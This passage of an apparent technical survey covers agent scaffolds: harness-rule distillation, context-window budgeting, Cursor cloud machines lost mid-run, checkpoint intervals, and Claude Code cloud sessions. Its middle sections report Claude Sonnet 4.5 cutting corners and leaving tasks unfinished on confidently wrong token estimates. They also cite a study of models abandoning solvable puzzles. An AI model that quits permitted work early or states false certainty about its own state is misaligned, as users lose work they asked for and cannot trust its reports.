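| None | 3.09 | 19.90 | 26.82 |
| Imitating the recorded actions | 2.06 | 55.92 | 2.40 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning methods | 7.72 | 28.64 | 37.61 |
| Distillation from a 32B teacher on the student's own runs | 15.61 | 66.21 | 41.04 |
| Harness Policy Distillation, native actions only | 20.58 | 43.74 | 39.96 |
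| Harness Policy Distillation, all three tasks | 22.98 | 49.23 | 41.22 |

The full method had the highest task success, but two of the baselines followed the scaffold's rules more often. The trained agent still failed the compliance measure in about half the tasks, partly because the measure requires a particular sequence of calls. Even so, the result is modest for a method that trains on the rules directly. The adaptation of *Training with Harnesses* to Pi did not improve on the untrained model's 3.09% task success.

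Plain imitation made the agent more compliant but its answers almost worthless. A separate diagnostic may help explain why. When given the correct beginning of an action, the imitation-trained model and the full method assigned similar probabilities to the next recorded tokens, with a median of 0.70 for both. When the models had to write whole actions themselves, 7.4% of the imitation-trained model's actions were valid in the current state, compared with 81.5% for the full method. The tool calls in the two sets of training targets match, so much of the difference probably comes from the surrounding text, which the base model itself wrote in Harness Policy Distillation.

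Most of the improvement came before the student trained on any control document. A student trained only on native actions reached 20.58% task success, although its teacher had used the documents. Training the student on the documents as well added 2.4 points in the main run and an average of 3.9 points over five further seeds. Adding only one of the two document tasks left task success at 20.58%, though adding document writing alone raised compliance with the rules from 43.74% to 48.03%. When the model learned actions first and then only document writing, task success fell to 7.03%, probably because it forgot some of what it had learned about acting.

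Training length also confounds the comparison. The full method used 60,000 training updates and the action-only version 20,000. After its first 20,000 updates, the full method scored only 16.12%, below the action-only version. The ablations don't include an action-only run of 60,000 updates, which would show how much of the 2.4 points comes from the documents and how much from longer training.

Better evidence that the documents help comes from new tasks. On 92 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, again in Pi and without further training, the full method solved 20, the best baselines solved 16, and the untrained model and the action-only version each solved 12. The sample is small, but we would expect this pattern if the model learned something about Pi from the documents that doesn't depend on the original tasks.

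### Rules about finishing, not about survival

The control documents for the Pi scaffold cover the phase of the run, which required steps are complete or pending, which calls are ready, and whether the agent may finish. Zhu and colleagues also built versions for other scaffolds. The documents for Compiler add the dependencies between calls that run in parallel, and those for OpenCode, a coding agent, add permission checks. The rules therefore include permitted actions, changes of state and the end of the loop.

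The documents do not cover whether files and processes survive. No field records where an artefact is stored, when the machine will stop or whether a background process will continue, and the program that writes the documents discards timestamps. The main test could not have exposed a wrong belief about whether files survive, because it replays recorded tool outputs and the agent has no working files to lose.

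The format could include such rules. A document might record that a report exists only on the local disk and that the agent must copy it elsewhere before finishing. The method requires the scaffold to be able to compute, before each model call, any field that describes the run so far. The scaffold can do this for a fixed time limit, but it would be harder to write down in advance when an idle environment will be reclaimed, and impossible to write down when it will crash.

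A more basic problem with hiding the document at deployment is that the student must infer its contents from its normal context. This works for a pending lookup, because the earlier calls are in the transcript, but the transcript often has no sign of how long a disk will last. If every training machine lasted an hour, the student could only memorise that figure, and would be wrong on a machine that lasts five minutes.

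The training data also consist of successful runs, so they contain few examples of an agent finding that its files are gone and rebuilding them. Zhu and colleagues note that training on states reached through errors would need verified corrections for those states.

### When the scaffold changes

Each scaffold in the study had its own documents and its own trained model. The models gained between 9.44 and 18.35 points of task success on ReAct, Compiler and OpenCode, so the procedure works on more than one set of rules. But the reported tests don't include a model trained for one scaffold and run on another, so they don't show whether a learned rule would carry over or become a wrong assumption.

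Training can leave an agent worse than an untrained model when its interface changes. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train small models on household tasks in a text game. They then merged the game's 13 tools into 5 with new names and updated the prompt to match. After the change, one agent trained with minimal information about the game's state succeeded in 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model without training. A similar agent, trained with a different algorithm, wrote malformed calls in 81.2% of its attempts, often with plausible tool names that did not exist.

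Agents trained with more information in their prompts handled the change better. The prompts included fuller tool descriptions, a list of currently usable tools and a note of what the agent was carrying. With the second algorithm, such an agent's success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6% after the change, and only about 4% of its calls were malformed. Agents that received this information only after training had success rates up to 22.5 points lower than agents trained with it.

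That result supports keeping the state of the runtime visible, whereas Harness Policy Distillation removes the control document after training. If a rule then changes, an agent that has learned the old rule and gets no description of the new one has nothing to correct it. The student practises acting with a document in view, so an operator could perhaps supply a new document with a new scaffold, but Zhu and colleagues report no test of this.

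Another remedy is to vary the rules during training. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) splits a scaffold into five components: the system prompt, the tools, the form of tool results, the handling of context and the required workflow. Three versions of each give 243 combinations. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on one combination scored 59.82 on it but averaged 48.12 on 18 combinations it had not trained on. Training across a different set of 18 combinations raised the average on the unseen ones to 58.60, while the score on the original combination was almost unchanged at 59.63.

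Even the agent trained on one combination did better on the unseen ones than the untrained model, which scored 34.80. So training on a single scaffold doesn't always make an agent worse elsewhere, although it did in the game. The unseen combinations were new mixtures of versions the broadly trained agent had already seen. On Claude Code, which was new to both agents, the advantage of varied training shrank to 3.6 points (49.62 against 46.02). The component closest to this subject is context handling, whose versions either kept the full history or replaced older turns with summaries. The scores don't show how much the agent learned about that component.

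Training on a variety of scaffolds may not be enough by itself. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness-S* that mixing Claude Code into a small model's training lowered its success on everyday app tasks in its original scaffold from 60.31% to 57.63%. Their method, which uses altered scaffolds only for tasks the agent repeatedly fails in the original, reached 67.56%. The gains carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent scaffold, though scores there remained lower than in the original. Training also changed how often the agent read back what it had last written, the kind of check an agent depends on to notice a missing file. The untrained model did this in 69.2% of runs, ordinary reinforcement learning cut the rate to 56.9%, and *Harness-S* restored it to 69.4%.

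Only one of these studies, *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026), trained agents in sessions where files carry over from task to task. It compared agents that start every task afresh with agents that work through up to 40 tasks in one session. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 45.8% of a set of coding tasks from fresh starts and 25.6% in long sessions. After ordinary reinforcement learning on single tasks, the gap was 21.9 points. Training in long sessions reduced it to 6.0 points, although the training tasks involved no software engineering and used a different scaffold. Most of that improvement came from practice with a long history, since single-task training that began from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens cut the gap to 6.3 points. Two much stronger models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, stayed close to their fresh-start scores without such training.

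In the coding sessions, the conversation and home directory carried over between tasks, but before each task the scaffold set the repository to that task's starting commit and notified the agent. An agent could therefore remember a fix that was no longer in the code. Froger and colleagues do not separate such outdated beliefs from other causes of failure, such as summaries that lose information, so their results do not show that the gap shrank because agents better understood what had carried over.

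## How Devin's builders found Claude Sonnet 4.5 misjudging its remaining context

An agent that works through a long session, like those in *No Reset*, eventually fills its context window, which limits how much text the model can process. The service that runs the model counts every token, so an agent could in principle have an exact count of how many it has left. In September 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misjudged this number.

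Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that the model improved Devin's planning performance by 18% and its end-to-end test scores by 12%, but that its unfamiliar behaviour had forced Cognition to rethink how it builds Devin. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that, according to Cognition, Sonnet 4.5 was the first model to be aware of its own context window. As it approached the limit, it began to summarise its work without being asked and made quicker decisions in order to finish.

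Cognition's researchers saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of context, even when plenty remained. They wrote that it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and was "very precise about these wrong estimates". Builders call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the label needn't imply any feeling.

All of this is a builder's observation, and Nolan doesn't report how many tasks ended early or how large the errors were. But Cognition saw both what the model stated about its limit and what it then did, whereas in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* nobody asked the agent what it expected to keep.

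### How a model can know what is left

A model can't directly measure how much of its context window is left, so it has to estimate unless the surrounding software puts a count into its context.

According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives its total token budget, normally 200,000, at the start of a conversation. After each tool call, it is told how much it has used and how much is left, for example 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. Anthropic trained the model to use these figures to keep working until the very end. It presented the updates as a way to prevent agents from abandoning tasks too early, but Cognition reported early abandonment in the same model.

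Nolan doesn't say whether the model was receiving these updates inside Devin, so the cause of its wrong numbers is unclear. If it was receiving them, it failed to use an accurate figure in its own context, much as the persistent-trained agent ignored a correct list of live variables. Otherwise, it was making up exact figures with nothing to base them on.

Even a correct count doesn't tell an agent whether to hurry. Write *W* for the size of the window, *U* for the tokens used so far and *N* for the tokens the task still needs. The space left is

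*R* = *W* − *U*,

and the agent has a problem only if *N* is greater than *R*. The updates supply *R*, but the agent has to estimate *N* by itself.

The agent also needs to know what happens when the window is full. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a recent Claude model that reaches the limit stops generating if nothing intervenes. If the scaffold compacts the context, however, the agent can continue, and it gains nothing by finishing early to stay within the window. Anthropic's prompting guide from the time of Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged that the model might try to wrap up near the limit if nobody had told it about compaction. The guide suggested a prompt telling the model that its context would be compacted automatically, that it should save its progress before then, and that it should never stop early because of its token budget.

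Newer models can receive a second countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory limit on the tokens a model uses over a whole task, including its reasoning and tool results. Anthropic's example for Claude Opus 5.5 sets the budget at 64,000 tokens. A developer may set such a budget to control cost even when the context window has plenty of room, so an agent that confuses the two countdowns will misjudge how much it can still read.

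### A larger window than the agent may use

Cognition worked around the problem by turning on a test version of Sonnet 4.5 with a one-million-token window while capping actual use at 200,000 tokens. Nolan reports that this made the model act as if it had plenty of room and restored its normal behaviour.

The table shows the arithmetic, on the assumption that the model receives the updates for the larger window.

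| Tokens used | Left before the cap | Left according to the update | Share of the stated window used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 165,000 | 965,000 | 3.5% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 850,000 | 15% |
| 200,000 | 0 | 800,000 | 20% |

The stated figure is always 800,000 tokens too high. Suppose the model has used 150,000 tokens and underestimates what is left by 60,000. With the ordinary 200,000-token window, it would estimate that it had already run out. With the larger one, it would estimate that it had 790,000 tokens left, so it would have no reason to rush. The cap also keeps costs down, since Anthropic charged twice the normal input price for requests above 200,000 tokens.

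Sonnet 4.5 evidently accounted for its limited context, and summarising and finishing up are sensible near a limit, but it misjudged where the limit was. The workaround replaced that error with a larger one in the opposite direction, which happened to produce better work. The change in behaviour suggests that the apparent size of the window, and not just the length of the conversation, was causing the shortcuts, although Cognition reported no controlled comparison.

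A drawback of the workaround is that the scaffold has to decide when to save or summarise work, because an agent that estimates it has 800,000 tokens left has no reason to write a handover note just before the cap. Cognition's researchers noted that they now had to plan around when the model would summarise by itself and when they needed to step in.

### What researchers have measured

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give up on solvable problems because they expect to run out of tokens. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so they could control the length of the answer precisely. A panel of language models then checked each reasoning trace for statements that the task was too long for the available tokens.

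Only 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's failures involved giving up for this reason, compared with 73.4% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek R1. The behaviour is therefore older than Sonnet 4.5 and also occurs in models from other companies. But each puzzle required one long answer, whereas Devin works through many tool calls, so Sonnet 4.5's low figure does not contradict Cognition's account.

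After each attempt, the experimenters asked the model how many tokens it had used. Models that had expressed the worry overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. With a 24% overestimate, an agent that had used 100,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window would think it had 76,000 left instead of 100,000. Cognition described an error in the same direction. But the models gave their estimates after the attempt, so the estimates can't show that a wrong estimate caused the model to give up.

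Controlling for the model and the number of disks, attempts in which the model expressed the worry were 15 percentage points less accurate, and the correct answers among them were 54% longer. Some of the worry may have been reasonable. A 12-disk puzzle takes 4,095 moves, so at ten tokens per move the answer alone would take about 41,000 tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues put the models' usual output limits at 60,000 to 128,000 tokens, which is enough for the answer but does not always leave much room for working it out.

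They also reduced the behaviour by fine-tuning a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such worry. On seven-disk puzzles, which were not in the training data, the detected rate fell from 0.63 to 0.34. Accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, because most of the attempts that the model no longer abandoned still failed.

Models also tend to misjudge how much more a task needs, but this error has the opposite effect. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget, then replayed each run up to a given step and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The replay included a summary of what the agent had used so far. Every combination of the five models and four environments produced more underestimates than overestimates. On SWE-bench, where agents fix real software problems, the correct figure fell within Claude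 Opus 4.7's predicted range only 30.3% of the time. In runs that eventually failed, models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone.

An agent will tend to keep going too long if it underestimates how many tokens its task still needs, and to stop too soon if it underestimates how many it has left. The two errors can also cancel. Suppose an agent has 80,000 tokens left and needs 60,000. If it believes it has 40,000 left and needs 50,000, it will stop unnecessarily. If it still believes it has 40,000 left but thinks it needs only 30,000, it will correctly carry on, even though both beliefs are wrong. Whether an agent finishes its task is therefore a poor test of whether its estimates are accurate.

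### How useful the model's notes were

Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes and summaries for itself without being asked, and Cognition saw this more often near the end of the context window. Whether such notes can replace lost context depends on what the model records. Nolan doesn't report how well the notes worked in Devin, but Anthropic has measured something similar.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) tested models on BrowseComp, in which agents search the web for facts that are hard to find. When their context grew too long, the models summarised it, a process called compaction. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to remember. Better searching probably contributed too, as the scores don't separate the two. But Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing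 from a larger budget, which suggests that its summaries weren't preserving what it needed.

Sonnet 4.5's notes were more useful when it could save them as files and reread them later. On BrowseComp-Plus, a related test, a memory folder raised the model's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%.

Anthropic also compared the notes two models kept while playing Pokémon, though the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement. After 14,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town. It had 31 files of notes, two of which recorded almost the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten files, one of which listed lessons from its own failures.

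Keeping the original text makes a poor summary less harmful. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's scaffold NOOA, which lets a model compact its history by replacing part of it with a summary, and retrieve the original later. GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved archived material after 19% of its compactions, and Kimi K3 after 7%. Without an archive, the models would have had to repeat the work or do without the information.

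### Progress files and context resets

Anthropic's engineers had the same trouble with Sonnet 4.5 in their own long-running agents. Their *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, described steady progress across many context windows as an open problem and proposed keeping the project's state in files. According to AI Engineer's summary of a later conference talk, a first agent turns a broad request, such as building a copy of Slack, into a list of features, a progress file, a Git repository and a setup script. The feature list records which features pass their tests, so a later agent can see what remains.

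A sample progress file in Anthropic's prompting guide records that the last session fixed login token validation and that the next step is to investigate a particular failing test. The guide recommends that an agent with an empty context window first check its current directory, read the progress file and the Git history, and run a basic test before building anything new, so it doesn't have to assume the state of the project. The files outlast the context window, but if the operator erased the machine's disk between windows, the agent would have neither the old conversation nor the notes about it.

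The files made context resets possible. In a reset, the scaffold clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a written handover, whereas compaction shortens the history and keeps the same agent going. While building whole applications, Anthropic found that compaction was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, because the model could still rush to finish afterwards. Resets solved this, but they made the system slower and more complicated, used extra tokens, and depended on the handover containing everything the next agent needed.

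With Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Its post on building applications says the new model had "largely removed" the behaviour, while its later guide and *Scaling Managed Agents* say the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". All three describe the same company's experience, and none gives a rate of early finishing before and after the change.

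Opus 4.5 may not have become better at judging its remaining context. In mid-2026, Anthropic listed Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as the models that receive running updates on their context window. The list included no Opus model. If Opus 4.5 never saw a countdown, it may have stopped rushing because nothing reminded it of the limit. A countdown can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet 3.7 often gave up on puzzles even though it received no such updates. Running Opus 4.5 with and without a countdown would have been a simple way to check whether it made a difference.

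Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, later said in Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 had once worked through the night for eight hours and made real progress. Earlier agents, he said, stayed on task for an hour at most. Alberti did not say how Devin handled the context window during that run, so his account doesn't show whether a better sense of the remaining context contributed to the improvement.

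The best measurements of a recent model come from Devoto and colleagues, who gave four models a live display of context use, a warning near the limit and a tool for summarising their own history. On research questions with a 64,000-token limit, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave its answer at the first warning, while the other three mostly summarised their history and continued. Across all the limits tested, Opus 5.5 used the tool in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others. With small context windows, it scored lower than it did when the scaffold summarised its history automatically. The warning was accurate, so Opus 5.5 was not mistaken about the limit when it finished early instead of making more room.

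The models had instructions to consider compacting only when they had used 85% of their space. Without that instruction, Opus 5.5 compacted regularly, and with a 128,000-token limit it typically first did so after using 16%. The display was still there, so Opus 5.5 probably wasn't compacting early because it misjudged the remaining space. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training which penalises long runs, as Kimi K3's did, may teach models to save tokens even when they have plenty. With limits of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no comparable loss.

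## Cursor cloud agents whose machines were replaced during the run

A scaffold can tell an agent exactly how much context it has left, but nobody can tell it when its machine will fail. In June and July 2026, one user of the coding tool Cursor lost three machines during long-running agent sessions. The user's forum posts and the replies from Cursor's staff describe which parts of the agent's environment came back. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported in late November that the product is now called Grok Build but keeps the same scaffold.

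According to Cursor's *Cloud Agents*, each cloud agent gets its own virtual machine, clones the user's repository onto it, works on a separate branch and pushes its changes back. This suits programming, where the result is usually a set of commits. But this user was importing data. The records went to an outside service, while the logs and output files stayed on the machine.

### Three lost machines

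The forum user durden described the June incident in *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*. The agent was running a Python script that made API calls and imported data in bulk. The script ran inside tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions running after the connection closes. After about an hour, the terminal sessions and files disappeared, and the agent was "oblivious to what happened".

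A Cursor employee examined the run and found that Cursor had lost the machine mid-session and built a new one from a snapshot of the environment. Cursor restored the conversation automatically, so the agent kept going.

On 6 July, the same user lost two machines. In the morning, Cursor cleaned up a machine that the agent was still using, and the agent moved to a fresh one. A few hours later the replacement stopped responding, and Cursor retried for about 30 minutes before replacing it too. Staff said the second failure had a different mechanism from the June one and tracked it separately.

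| Part of the environment | After the machine was replaced |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | Restored |
| Committed Git state | Restored |
| tmux sessions | Lost |
| Running import process | Lost |
| Uncommitted files | Lost |
| Output files stored only on the machine | Lost |
| Records already sent to the API | Outside the machine, so its loss did not delete them |

In June, staff told durden that committed work survives a rebuild. In July, they said that only "committed and pushed work" is guaranteed to survive. An agent should follow the stricter July rule, since an unpushed commit lasts only as long as the disk.

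### Why the agent was "oblivious"

The conversation survived because Cursor stores it separately from the machine. Ma explains in *What we've learned building cloud agents* that the agent's loop runs on Temporal, a system for long-running jobs that can recover from failures, and that Cursor keeps the loop, the machine state and the conversation state separate. Cursor can therefore replace a machine without ending the agent.

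The drawback is that the conversation still describes the old machine, including the tmux session where the agent started an import and the path where it wrote a log. The model will keep treating the import as running until a command returns something unexpected or the scaffold adds a notice. Guo and colleagues encountered the same mismatch between the conversation and the machine in their work on restoring machines to earlier states.

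The forum thread is only weak evidence of what this agent believed. "Oblivious" is the user's word, and neither side quoted the agent's messages. The thread doesn't identify the model, because the user had left that choice to Cursor's Auto mode. It also doesn't show whether the agent was told that its machine had been replaced. If the agent wasn't told, its belief was reasonable until it next looked at the machine. If it was told and carried on regardless, it made the same kind of mistake as the agents that ignored an accurate list of live variables.

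### How the agent could have found out

The most direct check is for the agent to look for the job among the tmux sessions and running processes, then look for the log file. A missing process alone is weak evidence that the machine has changed, since the import may have finished or crashed. If the log and every other file from the session are missing too, the machine has probably changed.

Boot time can also show that a machine was replaced. A machine that booted at 15:10 can't be the one on which the agent started an import at 14:00. On Cursor, a boot time before 14:00 is less reliable evidence that the machine is the same, because Cursor's machines start from copies of a snapshot, and a machine resumed from a snapshot of a running system may report an older boot time. A matching machine identifier has a similar weakness, because Linux normally keeps the identifier in a file on disk, so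 two machines built from the same disk image can share it.

According to Cursor's *Agent metadata*, an agent can read its agent ID and the time its current turn started, but the listed values include no machine identifier. The agent ID stays the same when the machine changes, so it doesn't show whether the machine was replaced. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs*, a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, dates the metadata page to 12 August 2026, so the feature may not have been available during the June and July incidents.

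Cursor's *Capabilities* describes another tool, which lists events from the current run, including when environment setup began and finished. A second setup in the middle of an import would suggest a new machine. But no event records the loss of a machine, so the agent would have to infer it.

An agent can avoid most of this guesswork by writing a random value to a file on the local disk, outside the repository, before it starts the import. It could also print the value so that it appears in the conversation. If the file is missing later, the agent should stop relying on the conversation's record of local files and processes.

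### Cursor's fault and the agent's possible mistakes

Cursor lost the machines, and its staff told durden that the loss "wasn't anything you did". The agent could not have predicted the failures, so it could only have made mistakes in how it prepared for them and what it checked afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues list conditions for safely tearing down a sandbox and rebuilding it between actions. The conversation must be stored outside the sandbox, later actions must not depend on background processes, and files that the agent will need again must be in designated persistent directories. Durden's import met only the first condition. Zhang and colleagues' controller would have detected the background process and kept the sandbox running. That would have prevented a deliberate cleanup like the one on the morning of 6 July, but not a machine failure.

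An import that takes hours has to outlast a single command, so running it in the background may have been reasonable. But relying on that process without saving its progress somewhere else would be a mistake. Durden wrote that the July run was "unable to resume", so there was probably no usable checkpoint. However, durden had been refining the task with the agent for weeks, and it's unclear from the thread who chose tmux or whether anyone had asked for checkpoints. The missing check after the restart is easier to attribute to the agent, if it had a chance to run a command before the user noticed the loss.

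Ma writes that early versions of Cursor's scaffold checked the agent's work after every task and forced a commit and push, and that Cursor later moved such logic into tools the agent controls. More therefore depends on whether the agent understands what will survive. The old rule would not have saved this import, though, because it applied only after a task ended.

Current models can add checkpoints when someone asks for them. In *LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications*, Nguyen, Bicer and colleagues (2026) removed the checkpoint code from 16 scientific programs and asked coding agents to rewrite it. They killed a process partway through each test run and checked that the program resumed and produced the right output. Across three models, the agents succeeded in 41 of 48 cases. The prompt included a request for fault tolerance and an explanation of a checkpoint library,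 so the result doesn't show that an agent would think of saving progress without being asked. But an import is much easier to checkpoint than most of these programs, because it mainly needs to record its place in a list.

### Other machine losses at Cursor

In some cases the loss is obvious. In *Cloud agent error*, another user saw the message "The execution environment has become unreachable", and sending the agent more messages did not help. About an hour later the environment seemed to be working again, but several hours of work were gone. Staff explained that Cursor sometimes recreates an unreachable machine, which restores the conversation but not file changes that the agent hadn't pushed. They suggested telling the agent to "commit and push after each step".

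This user could tell from the error message that something was wrong, whereas durden's agent carried on without apparent interruption. But the apparent revival could still mislead in the same way, because the user and the agent might mistake the new machine for the old one.

A job can also cause the loss of its own machine. On 15 August, IliasKarim reported four replacements in about two hours during a long Python job (*Ultra Cloud Agent VM recycled 4× in 2h (disk wiped)*, 2026). The user had ruled out any obvious memory problem, but Cursor's staff said the job had used up the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory, and that the operating system had then killed both the job and the programs Cursor uses to control the machine. Data that the job had copied to S3, Amazon's file storage service, survived.

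IliasKarim cited a line in the system log about a "virtual machine fork" as evidence of the replacements. Staff replied that the line appears at every boot, so it does not indicate a fault. An agent could still use the line's timestamp to tell that the machine had booted after the job began.

*Cloud Agent stopped running and could not be restored* (harrisonhou) describes a case in which too many compilers running at once used up the machine's memory. Cursor began preparing a new machine, but a Stop or Pause action cancelled the recovery. Staff advised running fewer compilers in parallel. An agent that is told only that its machine disappeared may start the same job again and lose the next machine too, so it needs to consider whether the job caused the loss.

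### How often to save progress

Saving progress takes time, so an agent shouldn't do it constantly. Let *C* be the time needed to save a checkpoint, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the working time between checkpoints. Saving costs *C*/*T* of the working time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and destroys *T*/2 of work, which adds a loss of *T*/(2*M*). The total is

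loss(*T*) = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

and it is smallest when

*T* = √(2*CM*).

This is Young's approximation. If a checkpoint takes one minute and the machine fails once every ten hours on average, *T* is √(2 × 1 × 600), or about 35 minutes, and the job loses about 5.8% of its working time. A ten-hour import would take about 10.6 hours on average with checkpoints and 17.2 hours without them, because it would have to start over after every failure. Both figures leave out the time needed to restart.

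The best interval changes with the cost of saving and the failure rate.

| Time to save a checkpoint | One failure per hour | One failure per 10 hours | One failure per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 4.5 minutes | 14 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 35 minutes | 110 minutes |

*DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, gives times of 0.1 to 10 seconds for copying a directory and 0.2 to 2 seconds for a snapshot of a small virtual machine. Copying the result to another machine takes longer, but a checkpoint left on the original machine would be lost if that machine were replaced. An import may need to save only a few numbers, so it could reasonably save them every few minutes.

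The formula assumes that failures occur at random at a constant rate, that a checkpoint takes much less time than the gap between failures, and that the saved state is complete. Nguyen and colleagues point out that failure rates and saving costs vary between platforms and over time. A rough estimate is good enough, though. In the example, saving twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the loss only from 5.8% to 7.2%.

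These assumptions don't hold when a job causes its own failures. According to IliasKarim's timeline, the job ran for 26, 19, 31 and 9 minutes before successive failures, an average of about 21. If each checkpoint took one minute to save, the formula would recommend saving every 6.5 minutes. That would preserve some progress, but the job would keep running out of memory until someone changed it to process the data in smaller batches, as Cursor's staff advised.

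The calculation also assumes that the job resumes promptly. If the agent believes the old process is still running, nobody restarts the import, and the time lost does not depend on how recent the last save was.

### Resuming an import without duplicates

A checkpoint for an import should save the position of the last record that the receiving service has confirmed, so that the import can continue from the next one. If the machine fails after sending more records but before saving its new position, the resumed job will send those records again. With a checkpoint every 35 minutes, it could repeat up to 35 minutes of work.

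*ACRFence* (2026) illustrates how a repeated request can do harm. An agent transfers $500 with a random reference number, then crashes, and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent makes the payment again but generates a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second transfer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the more general danger that an agent may write a slightly different request after a restore, which the server accepts as new.

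In that example, the restored agent has no record of a payment that was made, whereas durden's agent had a record of a machine that no longer existed. In either case, an import can avoid duplicates if each record has a fixed key from the source data, such as a customer number, and the service recognises repeated keys. The agent can also check which records the service already has, which would help if it wrongly concludes that the whole import was lost with its machine. Neither durden nor Cursor's staff said whether the incidents produced duplicate records.

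### What forum reports reveal about frequency

The threads show that Cursor's machines failed during runs, and staff traced several cases to specific causes. The failure rate can't be determined from the threads, because people whose agents work normally have little reason to post and nobody has published the total hours that agents ran.

The reports are difficult to count. Durden posted the July incident as a new thread, *Cloud Agent Environment Disappears Several Hours into running*, but staff merged it into the June thread, so one thread covers three lost machines. A user in *Cloud Agents Unstable* wrote that agents lost their connection "about 50% of the time", but a lost connection doesn't necessarily mean a lost machine.

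Ma reports that moving to Temporal raised reliability from about 90% ("one 9") to more than 99% ("two 9s"). If 99% reliability meant that one in a hundred one-hour runs lost its machine, the mean time between failures would be about 100 hours. Ma doesn't define failure, so the figure can't be used to find *M* for the calculation above.

### Cursor's later changes

In July, Cursor's staff told durden they were working on making long-running environments more resilient and letting output files persist when Cursor rebuilds a machine. In *Cloud agent error*, staff later announced changes that they expected to make agents more stable, but another user replied that the problem still occurred "quite a few times per day". Staff then announced further fixes aimed at machines becoming unreachable. The thread contains no later report from either user.

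In Cursor's *Cloud Agents Start 3x Faster with Builds*, from August, "more resilient agent runs" means that new agents start from the last working environment when an update breaks the current one. According to Cursor's *Cloud Agent Builds*, the snapshots behind this feature preserve the disk but not running processes. They are also taken before the agent starts, so they can't contain the output of an import that is under way. Another August release let Cursor agents pursue a goal through long sessions and gave helper agents their own machines, but the announcement doesn't cover what happens if a machine fails.

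The closest published step towards persistent outputs is Projects, which Tech Dev Notes first lists in September. In a project, Cursor keeps a set of files in sync across all the machines its agents use, and agents can add research and artefacts to that set. An import could save its position in one of these files if they sync often enough, but Cursor's announcement doesn't give the sync frequency.

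## Instructions, exit checks and restart notices in Claude Code cloud sessions

Cursor's users relied mostly on staff replies in a forum to learn what survives when a machine is lost. Anthropic has published more about Claude Code's cloud sessions, which also run on temporary machines. The scaffold's instructions require the agent to commit and push, and a stop hook checks the repository when the agent tries to finish. After a restart, a notice lists the commands and helper agents that stopped. Most of the evidence concerns the scaffold's messages and checks, and much less of it concerns what Claude believes about its machine.

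### From clone to fresh machine

A session starts on a new virtual machine with a copy, or clone, of the user's repository. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, as of July 2026, the session has everything the user has committed to the repository and nothing that exists only on the user's computer. When a user starts a session from the terminal, the machine normally clones the branch from GitHub, so unpushed commits are missing. If the branch isn't on GitHub, the session starts from an earlier pushed commit or from the default branch, and the terminal shows which one.

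Claude then edits files, runs commands, commits the changes and pushes them to a branch on GitHub. The proxy that holds the user's GitHub credentials accepts pushes only to the session's current working branch. A user can also continue the session in a local terminal, which brings over the conversation and the pushed branch but not the cloud machine's disk.

Claude can work on a repository that a user uploads from GitLab or Bitbucket, but Anthropic warns that the session can't push the results back to that host. An agent in such a session couldn't save its work by pushing, even if it knew exactly how long its machine would last.

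Anthropic reclaims the machine after what it calls "a period of inactivity". A session counts as inactive while it waits for the user to sign in to a connector (a link to an outside service) or approve a tool call on one. The agent can therefore lose its machine in the middle of a turn if the user takes too long to respond.

When the user reopens the session, Claude Code continues it on a fresh machine. The table follows Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026.

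| Part of the session | After the user reopens it | Notice to Claude |
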